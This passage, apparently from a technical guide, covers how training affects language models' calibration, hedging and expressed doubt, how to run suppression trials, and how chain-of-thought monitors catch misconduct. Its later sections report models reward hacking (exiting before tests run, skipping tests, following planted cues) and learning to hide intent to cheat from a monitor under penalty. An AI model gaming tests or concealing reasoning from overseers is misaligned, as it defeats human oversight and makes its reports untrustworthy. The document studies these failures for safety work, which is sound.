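Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models. They compared each pretrained model with its finished chat version on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

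| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. These figures use the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, which users never see, but the chat versions were also worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence. Part of the problem is that the models are overconfident in their own answers. Their confidence in an answer was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from the user. A tester can therefore get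 a less inflated estimate by presenting the answer as the user's.

ECE can improve even when a model's confidence has become useless. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a correctness reward on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But a model with 63% accuracy would also have an ECE of about 0.37 if it claimed to be almost 100% sure of every answer. The AUC was 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

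Leng and colleagues' results need the same care. The paper describes ordinary training with a reward model as harmful to calibration, yet ECE fell in nine of its twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, and accuracy rose in all nine. On grade-school maths, for example, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. After training, the two again added up to almost exactly 1. A team that tracked only ECE would have thought the model had become less overconfident. AUC is a better measure of whether the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

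### Reasoning models that doubt and answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. It compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths problems with missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less.

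The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. So keeping "wait" and "maybe" in the chain of thought does not ensure that users get a warning.

Some stages of training can make models abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it, as the scoring argument predicts. A system prompt describing when not to answer brought some of it back. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The program that labelled abstentions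 agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. This seems to contradict Kirichenko and colleagues' finding because the two studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues asked every model to state its confidence, while Kirichenko and colleagues looked at what models volunteered. A model may give a sensible estimate when asked and an unhedged answer otherwise. A developer whose users don't ask for a percentage should test the answers those users see.

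### Which parts of the reasoning support stated confidence

To find out where the better calibration came from, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on 1,000 trivia questions. They had GPT-4.1 remove either the words expressing doubt or the passages that explored alternatives and backtracked. The original model then read the edited reasoning and gave its answer and confidence.

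| Reasoning the model read | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without doubt words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

None of the edits changed accuracy by more than half a point, so an accuracy test would have found all of this material useless.

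Removing doubt words made calibration error (ECE) worse but improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC). The model became overconfident and gave almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, but its answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong. The change doesn't hurt someone who only wants to know which answers to check, but it does hurt someone who needs the actual odds. A developer could correct much of the miscalibration by replacing each stated level with the accuracy measured at that level.

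Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning worsened both measures, on these questions and on a second dataset. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these habits matter most for calibration. The habits probably do help, but the edit left only the passages that supported the final answer, and reading a one-sided argument may by itself make a model overconfident. On the trivia questions, ECE was slightly worse with the edited reasoning than with no reasoning. A useful control would remove an equal amount of supporting text and leave the alternatives in.

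Adding the habits gives stronger evidence because it doesn't involve damaged text. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models a few examples of reasoning that explored and backtracked, and all three became better calibrated on both datasets. For GLM-4, ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait" at the end did not reliably help, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

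### Finding the hedges that can go

Many hedges give the reader no information. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to all 1,000 answers in the earlier example, the hedged answers are wrong 20% of the time, which is the overall error rate. The phrase doesn't help the reader decide what to check, so it could be deleted without loss. Hedging right answers also wastes effort. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants made the right choice only 66% of the time while the AI hedged five correct answers, though they recovered to 98% afterwards.

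A model often uses both useful and useless hedges, so each hedging phrase needs its own count. Suppose another model also gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong.

| Phrase | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| "Please verify important information" | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| No hedge | 400 | 64 | 16% |

The request to verify appears regardless of how reliable the answer is, so it can be trained away, while "I'm not sure, but" marks the answers that most need checking. If a team counted both phrases as one kind of hedge, it would find an error rate of about 23% for hedged answers and 16% for the rest, and might remove both phrases because the difference looked small.

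The comparison should also stay within one kind of question. If a model hedges every medical answer and medical questions are harder, its hedges will appear informative, but a reader can learn from them only that the question was medical. A hedge is more useful if the model uses it mainly on its worse medical answers.

A tester can also compare a hedge with the model's own confidence, for instance by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the answer recurs. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines

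faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where decisiveness is how certain each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Suppose "I think it's Paris" has a decisiveness of 0.6 and the model answers Paris 19 times out of 20. The gap is 0.35, and the hedge is unnecessary. If the model flatly states a date that it gives only 6 times out of 20, the gap is 0.7, and a hedge is missing. Faithfulness over the two claims is 1 − 0.525, or 0.475. The average treats both faults alike, so a team that wants to remove only needless hedges should count them separately. Agreement with the model's own confidence isn't enough either, because a model can repeat the same misconception 20 times. The error rates are still necessary.

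Labelling the replies takes care. When Sadi and colleagues' two raters first coded the hedges, their agreement was 0.498 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They reread the definitions, coded again and agreed completely. The researchers also corrected the labels on 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer, many of which the raters had marked as wrong answers.

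Some developers limit the number of hedges instead of judging each one. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a quota of hedges that rises with caption length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over it. This discourages models from hedging everything to avoid blame for mistakes. But the penalty ignores where the hedges appear, so a model could meet the quota by dropping the useful ones.

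### Rewarding calibrated confidence instead

A developer who dislikes hedging phrases can try to preserve their function in another form, such as a percentage after each answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model to give one by changing the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

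p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.4. Some penalties that encourage honest confidence would not work here. With a logarithmic penalty, the same answer would earn about −0.31 on average at best, so the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns 0.

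In the experiment with missing paragraphs, the method reduced ECE from 0.37 under the plain correctness reward to 0.03 and raised AUC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, which is better than the 0.46 under the plain reward but far from perfect. These results come from one seven-billion-parameter model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the starting point also matters, because reinforcement learning can only choose among the confidence levels a model already produces. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to use a better range improved the results of five such methods.

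Other corrections can improve a model's overall level of confidence without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On science questions, this brought Llama3-8B's confidence closer to its accuracy overall (ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.027), but made it slightly less useful for picking out wrong answers (AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61).

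Rewarding "I don't know" directly is riskier. When *BAPO* (2026) gave half a point for it on questions where no attempt succeeded, the model learned to say it instead of attempting hard problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a reward on a small Qwen model with medical exam questions. Wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but right answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. Losing about one right answer for every wrong one avoided is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A hedged answer avoids this loss because it gives the user both the answer and a warning.

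A percentage can replace a hedge only if users see and understand it, and Zhou and colleagues note that people find numerical confidence hard to interpret. Developers can keep verbal hedges instead. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning that matches hedge phrases to how consistently the model gives an answer, without changing its underlying beliefs. Either way, a team can test the new signal and the old hedges on the same questions and compare how many errors a reader would catch by checking the same number of answers.

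## Running a small training trial first

To find out how the planned training will affect a model, a developer can run it on a small scale and measure the result. Prompts, token blocks and steering can give different results because they don't change the model's weights. Blocking a behaviour can make it look more useful than it is, because the model hasn't practised working without it. With training, the model may learn to do the same work in other words or inside its activations. Blocking can also make a behaviour look less useful than it is, because a model that can't write "wait" may write "hold on" instead, whereas training can weaken its tendency to express doubt in any words. Training can also change behaviours that the developer didn't mean to change.

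### Three versions of the same model

A good trial compares an untouched model with two trained copies. The control copy learns from examples that keep the behaviour, and the trial copy learns from examples that lack it. Otherwise the two sets of examples should match as closely as possible, with the same problems, similar lengths and only correct answers. For any measure M on which higher is better,

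cost of the training itself = M(untouched) − M(control)

cost of losing the behaviour = M(control) − M(trial).

Further training on almost anything can lower a model's scores by a few points, so without the control copy the developer would blame the whole drop on the missing behaviour. The developer should also confirm that the trial copy has lost the behaviour on new tasks and that the control copy still has it.

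The trial should test several strengths of suppression, for example by training further copies of the model with a quarter or half of the control examples replaced by trial examples, which lack the behaviour. If accuracy holds when half the examples lack the behaviour but drops by 10 points when all of them do, the developer can make the behaviour rarer but shouldn't eliminate it.

### Eight hundred confident solutions

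The self-distillation study by Kim and colleagues includes a similar trial. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct maths solutions that the model had written unaided, and another on 800 correct solutions that it had written with a worked solution in its prompt. With the solution in its prompt, the model expresses much less doubt. On a set of 100 hard problems, the average number of doubt words per response fell from 182.5 to 8.8.

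| Test | Untouched | Trained on unaided solutions | Trained on confident solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

On AIME 2024, the confident copy lost 34.6 points and the control copy lost 3.8, so the difference between the two sets of solutions accounts for 30.8 points. On MATH500, a much larger test, it accounts for 25.4 points. Every training solution was correct, so a team that checked only for right answers would have had no warning.

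### How self-distillation removes doubt

Most of the study concerns a training method that removes doubt without anyone asking for it. In self-distillation, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees a question x and writes a solution. The teacher sees the question and some extra information c, such as a correct solution. At every token of the student's text, training compares their predictions and moves the student's towards the teacher's:

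loss = sum over tokens of KL(student's prediction given x and the text so far ‖ teacher's prediction given x, c and the text so far).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q).

Suppose the student gives "Wait" a 60% chance and "So" 40%, while the teacher, who can see the solution, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.75. It would be zero if their probabilities matched. Training reduces the divergence by making "Wait" less likely, even if the student had good reason to stop and check. The actual runs used a symmetrical variant of this measure. Kim and colleagues found that student and teacher disagreed unusually strongly about doubt words. The divergence ranged from 1.9 times the average for the most common form of "Wait" to 6.8 times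 for one form of "Hmm".

The student therefore learns the teacher's confidence without having the teacher's information. Under this method the same 7B model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the teacher saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it, the student kept more of its expressed uncertainty and lost less accuracy. Prompting the teacher to express more uncertainty did not prevent a substantial loss of accuracy.

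The self-distillation runs used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO runs, which could have caused some of the damage. Lowering it to the GRPO rate slowed the decline, but the model ended up reasoning the same way as it did at the higher rate. A short trial at a low learning rate could therefore make a change look safe when it would do harm over a full training run, so it helps to save and test copies of the model throughout training.

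In one of the study's examples, the self-distilled model made a mistake that it might have caught if it had kept expressing doubt. The problem asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that, reading each row and column as a number, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The model worked out that each column's digits must sum to 9 and that the top row's digits must sum to 8. It then left out the second condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. It checked only the sample grid in the question, which satisfies both conditions. Trying a grid with 000 above 999 would have exposed the mistake, because its columns add up to 27. The GRPO model kept rechecking its constraints and got the right answer, 45.

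Self-distillation also changed more than the model's choice of words. Average entropy, here a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, fell from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. Doubt words tend to appear where entropy is high, at an average of 1.34, but they make up only about 1.4% of the text, so leaving them out would lower the average by little more than 0.01. The model had therefore become more certain about ordinary words too, which a token block would not have revealed. This is only indirect evidence that the model had fewer doubts about its solutions, since it can be sure of the next word without being sure of the answer.

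### Separating doubt from length

The trial can't separate less doubt from less reasoning, because the confident solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000.

Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO with a penalty on ten doubt words. For those words only, they replaced the usual credit:

credit for a doubt word = the smaller of its usual credit and −0.5.

In the earlier GRPO example, each token got a credit of 0.75 in the one successful attempt and −0.25 in the three failures. With the penalty, a "wait" gets −0.5 in all four attempts, so training makes it rarer even where it helped. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation.

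The penalty run had no teacher and no short solutions to copy, so neither can explain why the model got worse. This is stronger evidence that suppressing doubt words does damage. But the responses still became shorter, so the run doesn't show whether the damage came from removing doubts or from removing reasoning. The distinction may not matter to a developer who plans to suppress doubt, since doing so also shortens the reasoning. A developer who wants shorter solutions and would gladly keep the doubts would need to train two more copies to find out, one on short solutions with the usual density of doubt words and one on long solutions with the doubts edited out.

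The penalty run also lacked a sham control, such as a penalty on ten equally common neutral words. Some of the penalised words, including "check" and "likely", have uses besides expressing doubt. The study reports that training changed the frequency of doubt words 30 to 40 times as much as that of the average word. Comparing doubt words with other common words would be fairer, because most words in any vocabulary are rare, and the frequency of a word that appears once in ten responses can fall only slightly.

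Another possible cause is that the confident solutions were unfamiliar to the model. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) had a small Llama model write solutions with the reference answer in view, then counted the tokens that the model would have given less than a 40% chance without it. Harder problems produced more of these tokens, and performance after training fell further as they became more common. Difficulty could have caused both trends, so this doesn't establish that unfamiliar text caused the drop. In their separate study of doubt, Kim and colleagues instructed the model to write confident solutions without showing it an answer, and accuracy still fell after training. The trained reasoning models also questioned their own steps less often when no error was visible, as one would expect if lost doubt was responsible. But text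 written under an odd instruction may also be unfamiliar. A team can check by measuring the probability the original model assigns to each set of examples and choosing sets with similar probabilities.

Self-distillation doesn't always suppress doubt. In the experiment by Arib and colleagues, doubt words became more common as accuracy fell, and responses grew from 1,100 to 6,100 tokens. The researchers suggest that self-distillation copies the teacher's next-token predictions without showing the student which earlier steps to revisit. A trial that uses it therefore tests several things at once. Plain fine-tuning on matched examples is easier to interpret, unless the developer intends to use self-distillation.

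### Why the same suppression seemed to help in chemistry

Self-distillation had performed well before this study. In its developers' training logs for chemistry, scores rose faster than under GRPO while responses became much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of tasks.

The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. They were split 90/10 between training and testing, so every test question closely resembled many training questions. A model that has practised a routine hundreds of times gains little from asking whether it is the right one. A coding set on which the method also did well has just 131 problems, which were used for both training and testing, with extra hidden test cases added at the end. The maths runs drew on 14,000 different problems and ended with competition problems from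 outside the set.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths questions. With up to 128 questions, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses as little as an eighth as long. With 512, shortening the responses began to keep the training score below GRPO's. The order was reversed on AIME 2024 and MATH500, where the models trained on the fewest questions lost the most.

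This fits the explanation, but the variety of questions increased along with their number, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of variety. The study also did not test the chemistry model on an unfamiliar kind of chemistry question. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It retested two self-distillation methods on code, science, tool use and maths, and found that their gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. Most of the gains came from overfitting or from the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. The success in chemistry may therefore show that the model learned six kinds of question, and be weak evidence about whether doubt is useful to a chemist.

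In a trial, a developer can hold back a whole kind of question, for instance by training on five of the six chemistry tasks and testing on the sixth. This shows what happens when the routine doesn't fit, whereas holding back a random tenth of the questions tests the model on problems almost the same as those it has seen. The test should also include some problems harder than any in training. If a product will only ever balance reactions, its developer can reasonably ignore losses on other tasks, but most general-purpose assistants have less predictable users.

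The benefit of suppressing a behaviour also needs varied tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of misconduct. One team, which received scores from only one benchmark, tried to stop a small model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it was processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other, so the behaviour was largely still in place.

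### Whether the behaviour stays away

A trial usually ends when the suppression training does, but the model may be trained for months afterwards. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a suppression on how much it reduces the behaviour immediately, how well the reduction survives further training, and how much general ability the model keeps.

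The researchers first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted cue to a wrong answer. To measure the cheating rate, they took the questions a model answered correctly without the cue and calculated the share on which it switched to the planted wrong answer when the cue was added. The training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They then suppressed the cheating and trained the model further, either on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or on 2,000 new examples of cheating.

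| Method of suppression | Cheating rate afterwards | After unrelated training | After new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, makes the model continue from partway through its old cheating responses and rewards it for recovering, so the model practises stopping the behaviour as well as avoiding it. With the other two methods, subsequent harmless training nearly doubled the cheating rate. Another behaviour, giving harmful advice after training on insecure code, did not return after harmless training, so the durability of one behaviour doesn't reliably predict the durability of another.

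If you score methods only on how well they suppress the behaviour immediately, you may pick one that badly damages the model. On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent, which trains the model away from its cheating responses, achieved the lowest cheating rate of any method, 0.6%, but only because the model had more or less stopped answering. It answered just 0.7% of the cued questions correctly.

When a behaviour might be load-bearing, durable suppression makes a mistake harder to undo. But if the suppression is shallow, the behaviour may return in the next stage of training, and the trial will have measured a model that never ships. To check for this, a developer can give all three versions a sample of that next stage and repeat the measurements. If the control and trial copies have become alike, the suppression won't last, and neither will its side effects.

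### Behaviours that change together

Training a model to be warmer can also make it more likely to flatter. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the term "coupling" for cases where training one behaviour brings out another that nobody trained. They created couplings on purpose to study how these form.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictitious character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. This had no visible effect on how the model treated friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of duck-style science explanations that didn't mention friendship, and it began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning examples appeared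 in 23% to 93% of responses after both stages of training and in none after either stage alone.

The link was fairly specific. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a similar habit, such as an interest in chemistry instead of the character's interest in quantum mechanics, brought out the hidden behaviour in at most 10% of responses. However, when some documents linked behaviour A to B and others linked B to C, training on A brought out C in 64% to 100% of responses. No document described A and C together, so someone searching the training data for the source of C could easily miss it.

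These experiments used invented characters and added a behaviour, whereas our developer wants to remove one. But removing hedges also trains the model to sound certain, and its training data may contain many confident characters who share other traits. The trial therefore needs some measures with no obvious connection to the behaviour, such as flattery, refusals and honesty about mistakes.

Before training a model to stop hedging, a developer can do a quick first check by telling it to stop in a prompt and running a broad set of tests to see what else changes. When Hahm and colleagues only instructed the model to show the trained behaviour, the hidden one appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, and never in a model that hadn't read the documents. Comparing internal directions is less reassuring, because the hidden behaviour still appeared when the researchers steered the model along the trained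 behaviour's direction after removing the part it shared with the hidden one. Training against the hidden behaviour beforehand prevented it from emerging, but a developer would need to know what that behaviour is.

### A check that only catches collapses

Chen and colleagues checked whether each method for reducing misconduct had also reduced the model's general ability. After every attempt, they gave the model 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the untouched model's on any of the three.

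All ten of the chosen methods passed the check, but the paper's appendix shows that IFEval scores fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. The fix for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, also lowered the maths score by 10 points. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work, however, that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities".

They passed because the check is weak. With 200 prompts and a score of about 70%, each interval extends 6 or 7 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only after a fall of about 13 points. Testing the difference directly would flag a fall of about 9, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt could detect a smaller one. The results are also stronger evidence together than separately, because all ten scores fell. If the methods had no real effect on instruction-following, the chance of that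 would be about one in a thousand in independent tests. These tests weren't independent, because they shared their prompts and used only five starting models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

The check for needless refusals was much stricter. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to improve ten kinds of conduct at once, and a method failed if the trained model refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed for this reason. One of those 69 scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, while the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, more than half of the agents' apparent progress would have come from making the model refuse more.

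The results of the same run are somewhat reassuring about couplings. About a third of the methods improved all ten kinds of conduct, and only two of 340 attempts failed a check for any clear decline in one of them. Smaller declines were common, though. Resistance to giving harmful help slipped in 135 of the attempts.

### From small models to large ones

Trials take the least compute on small models, but the loss in performance can vary with model size. In the self-distillation study, AIME 2024 scores fell by 45.9% in Qwen3-1.7B and by 12.1% in Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues suggest that small models have a greater need to write down their doubts. On that evidence, a trial on a small model would overstate the loss in a large one. But the score of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had been trained to imitate a stronger model, fell by 40.7%, nearly as much as that of Qwen3-1.7B. Training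 history can evidently matter as much as size, so a small model from another family is a poor substitute for the model to be trained.

The ranking of methods can change between models. GRPO alone cut cheating to 6.6% in GPT-OSS-20B, but in Qwen3-4B it left cheating at 74.8%, and accuracy without the cue fell to 25.1%. He et al. attribute failures like this to a lack of variety in the model's attempts. If every attempt at a question cheats, they all earn the same reward, so each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from that question. A short round of fine-tuning on honest answers beforehand fixed this in Qwen3-4B, and GPT-OSS-20B didn't need it. After new cheating examples, plain fine-tuning also held up better than PEARL in Qwen3-4B, the opposite of the result in GPT-OSS-20B.

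Benefits have carried over to larger models more reliably. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters still reduced misconduct on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This doesn't show whether the costs carried over in the same proportion. A developer can get some idea by running the trial on two sizes of model from the same family. If the loss is smaller in the larger of the two, it may be smaller still in the full-sized model, but two sizes are too few for a confident forecast.

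The safest course is to repeat the trial on an early version of the model that will ship, which need not take much data. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its conduct, while the released version scored 72%. A trial on hedging or doubt would also need a control copy and more careful tests of ability, but the training could use as little data.

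## Checking that reasoning can still be used to catch misconduct

A chain of thought can be worth keeping even if it is rambling, repetitive and unnecessary for the answer, because an overseer reads it for signs of misconduct. A model that is about to cheat often writes down that it will. A developer loses this warning by training such remarks away because they look bad, or by trimming them along with other text. Capability tests won't detect the loss, and scores may even rise if the model cheats more.

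The reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do this step itself can still follow the working. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* similarly examines only whether a monitor can identify the key factors behind an answer. So a developer may be able to remove a lot of text safely, as long as it doesn't contain the evidence of misconduct.

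### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured the benefit while OpenAI was training one of its most advanced reasoning models on coding tasks. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests. It learned to get the reward without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the system skip them. Both methods spread to nearly every training task. They left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find each instance afterwards with a simple search and count how many each monitor had caught.

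Both monitors were copies of GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one they were checking.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor caught more cheating when it could see the reasoning, and its flags were nearly as accurate. About 77% of them matched one of the two cheats, compared with 81% without the reasoning, and some of the remaining flags were probably cheats of other kinds. The monitor did find some rarer cheats, such as placeholder code written where the tests covered little. Nobody knows how many of those it missed, so the 95% applies only to two common cheats that are easy to recognise in hindsight.

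### Penalising what the monitor flags

Once a monitor works this well, the obvious next step is to penalise whatever it flags. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed with the model's edits and failed without them. This measure misses some cheats, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, but it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

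Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more often. By halfway through, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another copy that earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training, this copy produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary one and cheated no more often. Later, it still cheated less than the ordinary copy, but it cheated at a significant rate and the monitor caught almost none of it. The model had learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning.

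This can do more harm than good. Suppose the ordinary model cheats on 60 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 57 of those cases. The penalised model cheats on 30 and the monitor catches one. Cheating has halved, but undetected cheating has risen from three cases to 29. A team that counted only the monitor's flags would see them fall from 57 to one and conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

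A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training while the penalty was still helping. Baker and colleagues could tell when it stopped helping because they had built tasks with a known way to cheat. They doubt that developers will have such a measure for harder tasks and more complex cheats, and suggest that it may be safer to use the reasoning only for monitoring, not in training.

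They also used the monitor as a filter, without training against it. The model retried each task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to 32 attempts. Midway through training, the ordinary model often had no attempt accepted, so its failure was at least visible. The penalised model could always get an attempt accepted, but from about a quarter of the way through training, that attempt was increasingly likely to be a cheat.

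The monitor in these experiments saw the reasoning but not the actions, and an edit to a test file is easy to spot in the actions. A monitor that read both would have caught many of the cases this one missed. The experiments therefore show that the reasoning stopped being informative, not that the cheating became undetectable. Subtler misconduct may be harder to spot in the actions.

### How thinking time, model size and training data matter

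OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports on 13 evaluations scored with g-mean², which is the share of misbehaving runs a monitor flags multiplied by the share of clean runs it does not flag. Some evaluations change the prompt and test whether the monitor can identify what altered the model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model followed. Others test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

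Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was much more effective than reading only the actions and answers. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether models adjust their moral judgements to please the user, so a good average score doesn't mean that monitoring will catch flattery.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Using the small model takes more compute when answering and slightly reduces capability,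 which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Other groups had seen the same early rise, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether developers can count on it. They used GRPO to train two small reasoning models on maths, code, science or instruction-following (prompts that set precise constraints on the answer), and on mixtures of these. They rewarded only correct answers and correct format.

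| Training data | Gain in g-mean² by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

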